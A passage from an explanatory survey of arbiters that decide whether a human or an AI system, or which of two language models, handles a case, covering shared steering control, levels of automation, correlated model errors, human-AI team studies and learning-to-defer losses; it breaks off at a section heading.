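# Third-party arbiters that decide which of two fallible agents should act

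## What an arbiter does and how it differs from the alternatives

An arbiter is a separate controller that decides which of two agents acts on a case, or which of them holds control for a while. The agents may be a person and an AI system, or two AI systems. Either can do the task, but may get it wrong. The arbiter does not do the task itself, and it can also choose the wrong agent. Arbiters have uses in cars, aircraft, cancer screening and services that pass requests between language models.

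*Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a driver and a lane-centring program both act on the steering wheel, while a separate arbitration module sets the maximum torque the program can apply. The module bases this limit on the car's distance from the centre of the right lane, the rate at which that distance changes (a stand-in for the driver's intention), and the distance to a vehicle in the left lane. Suppose the driver pulls out to pass a slow truck on a two-way road. If the vehicle in the left lane is far away as the car crosses the lane border, the limit falls to its lowest setting and the driver steers with little or no interference. If that vehicle is near, the limit rises to as much as 8 newton-metres and the wheel pulls back towards the right lane.

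In another manoeuvre, a motorcycle swerves into the car's lane, and the torque limit rises from 3 to 12 newton-metres once the predicted gap drops below 50 metres. Marcano and colleagues put the torque needed to override a driver at more than 10 newton-metres. By that figure, the arbiter only resists the driver in the passing case but overrides the driver in the motorcycle case. Eight volunteers tried both manoeuvres in a simulator, and safety and acceptance were better with the support than without it. The test shows that the mechanism works, but eight people are far too few to show how often it would choose the wrong agent.

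The arbiter assigns authority, which is the right to act, or to decide who acts, without another party's approval. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review, distinguishes authority from control, which is the power to influence what the vehicle does, and from responsibility, which is being answerable for the result. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, told a 2026 conference that under US aviation rules a pilot can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, but stays responsible for the flight throughout (Aerospace America, 2026). An arbiter that moves authority to the automation therefore leaves responsibility with the pilot.

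### Who makes the decision

A designer can give the decision to one of the two agents, to the person in every case, or to a third party. Each option requires different information.

An AI system that decides for itself when to hand over must estimate its own chances on the case and the other agent's. *Who Takes the Lead* (2026) tested four language models on tasks where sometimes the AI and sometimes the human had the shorter route to the goal. Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT 5.6 Sol always began by acting themselves when their own route was shorter or the routes tied. When the human's route was shorter, they involved the human in 82.5% of first decisions and kept the other 17.5% for themselves. An agent that misreads a case may also misread its chances of getting it right. Pritchett complains that most automation in aviation cannot recognise its limits and call for help at all.

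If the person always decides, they have to follow what the automation is doing, notice when it goes wrong, and judge whether taking over would help, all in the time available. Pritchett pointed out that people are poor monitors of rare failures. The engineer William Rouse, quoted in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), added that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without it. People run short of attention just when the aid is most useful. Whether the person should still have the final say is a separate dispute.

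An arbiter doesn't need to know the right answer, as long as it can tell which agent is more likely to have it. It can also weigh considerations other than accuracy. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) had language models act as the arbiter, allocating tasks between a human worker and an AI at different stakes, and modelled their choices using both the gap in accuracy and the worker's experience of the job.

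The weak point of a third-party arbiter is its source of information. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, describe arbiters that adjust the automation's help according to the pilot's workload, measured while the automation is already helping. Faulty help changes the flight path, which changes the measured workload, and the arbiter keeps allowing the faulty help because it relies on that measurement. Their remedy is to run a model of the pilot and aircraft without assistance alongside the real flight. This model sets the acceptable range of workload, and a further constraint limits how far the real aircraft can stray from the modelled one. Switching the automation off always satisfies the constraints, so the arbiter always has a permissible option. In simulations of an F-16 holding a pitch angle under four severe faults, the workload limits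 no longer drifted. The protection depends on how accurate the pilot model is, and this version is linear and assumes a well-trained pilot.

Doing without an arbiter can also be dangerous. Uzun and Yildiz cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had fixed authority. When a sensor failed, the software intervened repeatedly, with catastrophic results.

Real systems don't always fit neatly into these categories. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator with a switching rule built into the steering system. If the driver turns the wheel with more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, the automation's authority drops to zero. It returns gradually after the driver's torque has stayed below that level for more than a second. In one sense the driver decides, by turning the wheel, but the engineers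 chose the threshold and delay that determine how long a hesitant driver keeps control. Language-model services vary in a similar way. A router picks a model before any model has answered, whereas a cascade lets a cheaper model answer first and then applies a rule, sometimes using that model's own confidence, to decide whether to escalate to a stronger one. Other controllers learn their switching rule from data.

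### Sharing control and trading it

Two agents can share control, acting on the same function at once, or trade it, passing control back and forth so that only one has it at a time. Inagaki, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, divides sharing into extension, where one party adds to the other's power, as in power steering; relief, where the computer reduces the workload, as in lane keeping; and partitioning, where each takes part of the function, as when a driver steers and the car holds its speed. Trading requires deciding when control should pass and to whom, which sharing can avoid.

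George and colleagues compared shared and traded control with 24 drivers who had to overtake on a two-way road. In every automated trial, the automation silently failed and steered towards a motorcyclist. When drivers shared the wheel, they reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner, used less peak force, and kept a longer minimum time to collision. They also made more takeovers, but that result is hard to interpret because the study counted a takeover in the shared mode whenever the two torques began to oppose each other, and in the traded mode whenever the driver's torque crossed the threshold. The traded mode also lacked the warnings and takeover requests that a production car might give, and George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary.

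Still, one would expect this difference, because a driver whose hands are already on a moving wheel has less catching up to do. But when control is shared, both agents' mistakes affect the steering. An arbiter that trades control between the agents can exclude one agent's mistakes entirely, provided it picks the right agent.

### Levels of automation

The best-known way to describe how much a computer does comes from a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Inagaki gives a later, simplified version of their ten levels, which runs roughly as follows:

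1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
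10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 upwards the computer can act without consent. Inagaki places the collision-avoidance system in airliners at level 4: it tells the pilots to climb or descend, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre. An automatic system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground is at level 6. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. One machine can also be at different levels for different jobs, such as a high level for gathering information and a low level for choosing an action.

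The standards body SAE defines a shorter scale for driving, with six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). According to *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), the car steers and accelerates under constant human supervision at the intermediate levels. At the higher levels, it handles all driving within defined conditions and returns control when necessary.

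Both scales describe the relationship between one automated system and one person, and neither has a level for a third party. An arbiter is better thought of as something that moves the system between levels while the system is running.

### From fixed lists to changing allocation

Early designers expected the division of work between people and machines to stay fixed. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (edited by Fitts, 1951) listed what each did better. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing and recalling large amounts of information, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at working quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. A designer who followed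 the list literally would permanently assign each function to whichever side does it better.

The contributors to the original Fitts report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, as de Winter and Dodou note in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011). Several abilities the list credits to humans, including pattern perception and storage, no longer give them an advantage. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list because it captures the main regularity in automation, that a function tends to pass to the machine once the machine does it better. The list's harshest critics reply that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, since automating one function changes what the person is good at. The list still holds up on narrow physical tasks. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), a person and a robot divided control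 of position and force, and participants preferred the division that followed Fitts to its reverse.

In the 1970s, Rouse's group at the University of Illinois was working on cockpit automation and found situations where pilot and computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two courses conflicted. Often either could have done the job acceptably, so there was little reason to assign it permanently to one, and a better list of which tasks belong to whom would not have solved the problem. The idea that followed, adaptive aiding, is that the computer's share of the work should change with the situation.

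Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, treated the cockpit as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and are handled by "two very different and imperfect servers", the pilot and the computer. One rule they took from queueing theory switches a server on when more than M tasks are waiting and off when m or fewer remain. If, for illustration, M = 4 and m = 1, the computer starts work when a fifth task is waiting and stops when one is left. The gap between M and m prevents control from switching back and forth too often, which matters when there is a switching cost, meaning that something is lost at each switch. Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, proposed a backup computer that uses this kind of threshold to take responsibility when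 the person's workload becomes excessive and give it up when the load is acceptable again.

Later systems have used other triggers, which Inagaki groups into critical events, measurements of the operator, and models that predict the operator's state. Critical events are the easiest to detect but indicate workload only indirectly. Measurements such as heart rate or pupil size reflect the individual operator's state, but they may change only after help was needed. A good predictive model, if one exists, could give earlier warning.

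Control can change hands during operation without the change being adaptive. Inagaki describes a crew who have set up an automatic landing when the air traffic controller sends them, because of strong winds, to a runway that isn't equipped for one. They must switch off the autopilot and fly by hand over mountains, under time pressure. No rule about performance or workload triggered this change, and it gave the pilots control when they were already busy.

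On the whole, the evidence favours adaptation. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. Research on whether it helps operators recover when the automation fails was more limited.

### Acting, asking or waiting

In a mixed-initiative system, either party may start an action. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) lists twelve principles for such systems, including that software should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, ask when that uncertainty matters, and make its mistakes easy to undo. Mutlu's 2026 university course on interaction design still presents the paper as the foundation for software that acts unprompted.

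Horvitz's example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to schedule something. It then acted, asked or waited, whichever had the highest expected value. The user could also start it with a click. Suppose the outcomes have these values, invented for illustration:

| | User wants help | User does not |
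|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Take acting and waiting first. Acting is worth 1.0p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.9p. Waiting is worth 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p), or 1 − 0.6p. The two are equal at p = 0.6, which is Horvitz's threshold p*. In general

p* = L / (L + B),

where L is the loss from acting when the user does not want help (here 0.9) and B is the benefit of acting when the user does (here 0.6). If the user is in a hurry and the value of waiting when help is wanted falls from 0.4 to 0.1, then B rises to 0.9 and the threshold drops to 0.5.

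A third option is to ask the user, which is worth 0.7 + 0.15p. With the values in the table, the software should wait when p is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act when it is higher. If the burden of each question on the user lowered the value of asking by a further 0.15 or more, there would be no range of p in which asking was the best option. The choice would again be between acting and waiting, as it roughly is when a driver is about to hit a motorcycle.

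This relies on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often it proves right. If LookOut reported 0.85 confidence that users wanted help with messages where they wanted it only half the time, it would act, even though the expected value would be 0.55 for acting and 0.775 for asking. LookOut also waited longer to offer help with longer messages, because Horvitz found that users spent more time on them before they would accept it.

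LookOut is one of the two agents, and it has to estimate what the user wants. An arbiter compares expected values in the same way, but it has to estimate which of two fallible agents will be right, and those probabilities are usually harder to estimate.

| Design | Agents | Information the rule uses | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering arbitration, Marcano and colleagues | Driver and lane-centring program | Lane position, drift, distance to another vehicle | Continuously |
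| Traded steering, George and colleagues | Driver and steering automation | Driver's torque on the wheel | When torque crosses 0.2 newton-metres, or stays below it for over a second |
| Adaptive aiding, Chu and Rouse | Person and backup computer | Person's workload | When workload crosses a threshold |
| Ground-collision avoidance, Inagaki | Pilot and automatic recovery system | Predicted impact, pilot's response | After an unanswered warning |
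| LookOut, Horvitz | Email user and scheduling assistant | Text of the message | After the user opens a message |
| Router | Two language models | The request | Before either model answers |
| Cascade | Cheaper and stronger language models | The request and the cheaper model's answer | After the cheaper model answers |

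## Checking whether an arbiter can beat the better agent alone

An arbiter is worth building only if it does better than giving every case to the more accurate agent. Whether it does depends on how often one agent fails where the other succeeds, and on how well the arbiter chooses between them in those cases.

### The break-even test

Call the more accurate agent A and the other B, and suppose both have answered the same cases, for which the right answers are known. Each case then belongs to one of four groups: both agents are right, only A is right, only B is right, or neither is. The arbiter's choice makes no difference when both are right or both are wrong. It matters only in discordant cases, which exactly one of the agents would get right. If q is the share of discordant cases in which the arbiter picks the right agent, then

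team accuracy = both right + q × (only A + only B).

A alone scores "both right" plus "only A", so the team beats A when

q > only A / (only A + only B).

Suppose the four shares are 75, 15, 5 and 5%. A alone scores 90%. A perfect arbiter, which always picks a right agent when there is one, would score 95%. The break-even value of q is 15/20, or 75%. An arbiter with a q of 80% brings the team to 75 + 16 = 91%, one point more than A alone.

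An arbiter that always picks A also has a q of 75%. Tossing a coin gives a q of 50% and a team accuracy of 85%, halfway between the two agents' accuracies. An arbiter can therefore choose much better than chance and still make the team less accurate than A alone.

If the shares are instead 78, 12, 2 and 8%, the agents are as accurate as before, but their errors overlap more. The perfect arbiter reaches only 92%, break-even rises to about 86%, and the arbiter with a q of 80% makes the team worse than A alone. The table adds a third pair with the same accuracies and unrelated errors. Its last row gives the correlation between the agents' errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and rises as the agents fail on the same cases more often.

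| | Unrelated errors | Some overlap | More overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 75% | 78% |
| Only A right | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| Only B right | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Neither right | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| A alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Perfect arbiter | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| Break-even q | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| Team accuracy at q = 80% | 92.8% | 91% | 89.2% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A designer needs both agents' answers to the same cases, not just each agent's accuracy. These answers are harder to get once the system is live and only the chosen agent's result is visible.

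One can also think of the arbiter as starting with A and switching some cases to B. A switch gains a case if only B is right and loses one if only A is right. With some overlap, there are three cases that only A gets right for every one that only B does. If the arbiter switches 60% of the cases that only B gets right, it must switch fewer than 20% of those that only A gets right to beat A alone. With more overlap, the ratio is six to one and the limit falls to 10%.

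If the agents are equally accurate, the arbiter's break-even point is 50% however much their errors overlap. More overlap shrinks the possible gain but doesn't raise the skill the arbiter needs. This analysis treats every error as equally serious and ignores the overhead of switching agents and the price of calling a second model.

No arbiter can get a case right by choosing between two agents that are both wrong. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) give an example with 25 cases, in which the AI is wrong on 13, the human on 15, and both on 5. An arbiter that picked the correct agent whenever there was one would cut the AI's 13 errors to 5. To do better, the two agents would have to work out an answer that neither had reached alone. For example, a radiologist and an AI might make different wrong diagnoses, then find the right one by combining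 the scan with the patient's history.

According to Hemmer and colleagues, useful differences between agents arise either because one has information the other lacks or because they process the same information differently. In one of their experiments, people estimating house prices could see a photograph of the house, while the AI had only tabular data. A designer can look for such differences before collecting any answers from the agents.

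### Language models often fail on the same cases

Using models from two companies does not guarantee different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random wrong answers would match a third of the time. On the second, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

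These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how common such questions are, but they do show that an arbiter cannot rely on disagreement to reveal them. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. That model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. A language model arbiter could similarly favour whichever agent shares its mistakes, which would lower q.

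*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures the correlation directly, using models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 test pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two agents are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, a perfect arbiter would gain about 3.2 percentage points over either agent alone, compared with 7.4 if the errors were independent.

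Pairing one of these frontier models with a smaller open-weight model lowered the error correlation to about 0.07, but the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time. If one agent is 92% accurate, the other is 66% accurate, and their errors correlate at 0.07, a perfect arbiter would reach about 96.4%, slightly more than with two frontier models. However, the arbiter's break-even accuracy rises from 50% to about 87%. For most real arbiters, two frontier models are probably the better pair, even though their errors overlap more.

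Some of the measured overlap in errors may come from faulty test questions. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error, and this matters most for accurate models, which have few other errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions, shared misconceptions and biases from training as possible causes of the overlap it found between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models in that comparison got six of the questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude both had high confidence in the wrong answers they shared, so confidence scores would not have revealed these errors to an arbiter. The sample is too small to say how common this is.

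Errors also overlap in forecasting, where nobody knows the answer in advance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The gap between the models and humans is still large, although the human figure comes from other research.

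A person and a model may make a better pair than two agents of the same kind. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, in which doctors and AI systems made systematically different errors. Groups that included both were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. The mixed groups pooled their diagnoses instead of choosing one agent, but the same differences would give an arbiter cases where the agents disagree.

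### What happens when people take advice from AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, combinations did better than the human alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

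Results varied widely, depending most on which agent was stronger alone. The combination beat both agents by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Combinations also did worse than the better agent alone on tasks that involved choosing or estimating an answer. They did better by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, but there were too few such comparisons to rule out no effect.

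In one study, people and an AI together beat the better of the two on one task but not on another, although the interface was the same and the AI scored 73% on both. People sorting bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was better than the 64% expected from tossing a coin between the two answers but still below the AI's own score.

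Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may be that people tend to keep their own answer. A person who is the stronger agent then starts at the better agent's score and needs only a few good switches to beat it, while a person who is the weaker agent starts below that score. In the pair above with shares of 75, 15, 5 and 5%, B starts at 80%. Even if B never deferred to A wrongly, B would have to defer on two-thirds of the cases that only A gets right to match A.

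In over 95% of the human-AI systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The person was therefore both one of the agents and the arbiter, and the AI's output could change their own answer. The negative average is good evidence that people in this position often choose too poorly to beat the better agent, but weak evidence about separate arbiters, which these experiments hardly tested. Only three experiments assigned parts of the work in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

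The overall pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better agent by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results, but this finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

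Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the earlier experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better agent alone when people got feedback (0.12) and worse when they didn't (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. The objection is still fair, because people who never learn which answers were right have little basis for deciding whom to trust.

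### Letting the AI or the person delegate

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested whether the person or the AI should choose who classifies an image. Online workers and an image classifier, GoogLeNet Inception v3, both classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten labels for each. One group worked alone. A second could hand any image to the AI without seeing its answer. In a third condition, the AI kept an image if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed it to a person. Passing a case from a model to a person or to another model is called deferral.

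The published accuracies imply that both agents were right on about 58.8% of images, only the AI on 18.2%, only the person on 12.9%, and neither on 10.1%. The q values below follow from these four shares and are approximate because different people took part in each condition.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 41% |
| People may delegate to the AI | 74.0% | 49% |
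| AI alone | 77.0% | 59% (break-even) |
| AI may delegate to people | 87.0% | 91% |
| Perfect arbiter | 89.9% | 100% |

The AI's rule captured most of the possible gain. Only 3 of the 146 people paired with the AI brought the result below the AI's own score. The exact threshold mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 84% for any value between 65% and 81%. The researchers simulated the handovers afterwards, using people who had classified all 100 images, so nobody had to respond to a live request.

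The AI here was one of the two agents, but a separate arbiter could apply the same rule if it had the AI's confidence score and the average human accuracy. The rule worked because the AI's confidence was well calibrated, averaging 76.9% while the AI got 77% of the images right.

The same approach worked on blurred images, which were harder than those in the AI's training data. The AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people scored 48%, but letting the AI delegate when its confidence was below 50% raised accuracy by nine points over the AI alone. That threshold was the best of those tried on the same images, so the gain on new ones might be smaller. In a separate 2023 experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, Hemmer's group trained a model to predict people's answers as well as its own, and to give each image to whichever it predicted would do better. Accuracy reached 84%, compared with 67%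 for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

To find out why people delegated so badly, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 participants, who rated their certainty on each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. A second group was taught to keep an image only if their certainty was 4. For a third group, the software applied that rule automatically. The share of images delegated rose from 13% in the first group to about 34% in the other two, so reluctance to use the AI was not the main problem. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% in the first group to 76.7% in the second and 77.5% in the third, not statistically better than the AI's 77%.

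Fügener and colleagues favour the explanation that people had poor metaknowledge, meaning they did not know what they knew. People's certainty tracked accuracy on easier images but had almost no relation to it on images that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, so they kept and delegated those harder images more or less at random.

Under the automatic rule, the AI answered every image that people delegated, so the team could differ from the AI alone only on the images that people kept, which were the ones they were surest about. Since the team finished half a point ahead, people beat the AI by less than one point on those images. Most of them were easy for the AI too. A person's certainty helps in choosing between agents only if it identifies cases that the other agent would get wrong.

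Feedback alone did not improve delegation. In 2021, Fügener and colleagues showed 141 people the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. These people delegated about as often as a group without feedback (12.4% against 12.0%) and were about as accurate. A later experiment, *Enhancing AI Use*, tested the effects of showing people the AI's certainty before they decided whether to delegate and telling them afterwards whether the AI was right. Either one alone had no effect on joint performance or made it worse. With both, people could see how sure the AI was about each case and learn how far to trust that figure. They delegated more often, chose better cases to delegate, and did better overall.

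## Setting the rule for one-off decisions

A confidence threshold like the one in the Fügener experiments suits separate cases, such as X-rays or insurance claims, where nobody has to hand over control partway through. A better rule also accounts for how good the person is at the particular case and what the person's time costs.

### Chow's rule for rejecting a case

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − p is less than c, or

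p > 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2. For a yes-or-no question, the system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects the case otherwise. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer because both are above 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, the system never rejects a case, because the more likely of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5.

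Chow's c is the same for every case. That is reasonable if rejected cases go to a further test that always settles them at the same price, but not if they go to a person who is good at some cases and bad at others.

### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed cost of rejection in Chow's rule with the expected loss of the next decision-maker, and called the result learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the kind without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection with a fixed cost is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss never varies.

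Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule. Let m be the model's chance of being right on a case, h the person's chance, and c the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error. The arbiter should pass the case to the person when

h − c > m.

Suppose the model has a 0.80 chance of being right on a claim, the person has a 0.85 chance, and using the person's time counts as 0.10 of an error. Then h − c is 0.75, which is less than 0.80, so the model keeps the claim even though the person is more accurate. The expected loss is 0.20 if the model keeps the claim and 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 if it passes the claim on. The person should take the claim only if using their time counts as less than 0.05 of an error.

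This version treats all errors as equally bad. When a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, the arbiter has to compare the expected harm from each agent's errors instead of their chances of being right. In either version, the arbiter needs an estimate of h before the person has looked at the case, and the person may have information the arbiter lacks, such as a patient's history.

### Calibration

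The rule works only if m and h are well calibrated. As Verma and Nalisnick (2022) write in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, when a system puts the expert's chance of being right at 70%, the expert should be right about 70 times in 100.

Suppose the model in the worked case is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.80. The arbiter still compares 0.75 with 0.80 and leaves the claim with the model. The true expected loss from that choice is 0.40, against 0.25 for passing the claim to the person, so the mistake adds 0.15 per claim. Over 1,000 such claims, the model makes 400 errors where the person would have made 150. The time saved is worth 100 errors, so the net loss is equivalent to 150 errors.

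If the model were right 76% of the time when it reported 0.80, the poor calibration would not change the decision here, because 0.76 is still above the threshold of 0.75. Errors in the estimates matter when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds make sense for a model that is overconfident about one label but not others.

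A designer can check calibration by grouping past cases by reported confidence and comparing that confidence with how often the model was right in each group. If the two differ, a simple correction fitted on cases held back from training often helps. But calibration is not enough. A model that is right on 80% of cases and reports 0.80 every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help the arbiter tell easy cases from hard ones.

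### Three ways to obtain the rule

The simplest option is a threshold on the model's confidence. With h at 0.85 and c at 0.10, the model keeps every case where its confidence is at least 0.75. The threshold ignores variation in h. Cascades of language models often use one.

A second option is to leave the model as it is and train a separate deferral model. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained extra predictors to estimate where the algorithm and the doctors would go wrong. The arbiter then compares the two estimates for each case. This requires a set of cases with known answers that the person has also judged, but it works with a model that someone else built and nobody can retrain. CoDoC, a system for breast screening, uses this approach.

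The third is to train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can specialise in the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the advantage with two groups of cases and an expert who is always right about the larger group. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may end up bad at both, whereas joint training can fit it to the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. In 200 simulated trials of a similar set-up, joint training beat the comparison of separate confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1).

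### Losses for joint training

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the system is doing and that the training procedure reduces step by step. Madras and colleagues used the loss of the whole system. If the system passes a case on with probability π, its expected loss on that case is

(1 − π) × model's loss + π × person's loss.

They tested this with simulated decision-makers on data about reoffending and patients' health. In one test, the decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but the researchers flipped 30% of its answers for one group (younger defendants in the first dataset, men in the second). This made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The jointly trained system passed it fewer cases from that group, an adjustment that a threshold on the model's confidence could not have made. The best versions of the system beat both the model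 and the decision-maker.

The loss does not always work, though. When Mozannar and Sontag applied a version of it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images kept falling towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the model always looked better than the expert.

One might try to minimise the number of errors directly, but a small change to a model usually leaves that number unchanged, which gives the training procedure nothing to follow. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label, so a ten-class model has eleven outputs, which add up to 1. Their loss for each training case is

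−log(output for the right label) − [1 if the person is right, otherwise 0] × log(output for "defer").

If the person is wrong, the second term disappears and the system trains like an ordinary classifier. If the person is right, training pushes up both outputs. Once trained, the system defers when "defer" has the largest output.

Suppose the worked case has two labels and the person's time is free. Minimising the expected loss then gives outputs in the ratio 0.80 : 0.20 : 0.85, or about 0.43, 0.11 and 0.46 after dividing by their sum. "Defer" is largest, which is correct because 0.85 is more than 0.80. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, in general, minimising the surrogate gives the best rule if training can choose among all possible functions. This property is called consistency.

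On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, the surrogate beat comparing separate confidences by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images, the gap grew to almost eight points (70.1% against 62.3%). In a test using real people's labels for the same photographs, the surrogate reached 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for comparing confidences and 95.2% for the average person alone. However, it passed 48% of the images to people, compared with 21% for comparing confidences, so which method is better depends on c.

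Verma and Nalisnick found another weakness. In principle, one can recover h by dividing the "defer" output by the sum of the others (0.46 / 0.54 is 0.85). But nothing in the training keeps the "defer" output below 0.5, and above 0.5 the implied chance that the person is right exceeds 100%. This happened on 39.4% of the test images in their simulation. Even after they capped the estimates at 100%, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points. Their loss, which trains a separate yes-or-no output for each label and for "defer", cut the gap to 3.01 points with no loss of accuracy. An arbiter can sometimes make the right choice with an impossible value of h, but anyone who later wants to change c or rank cases needs an accurate one.

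### How hard the training problem is

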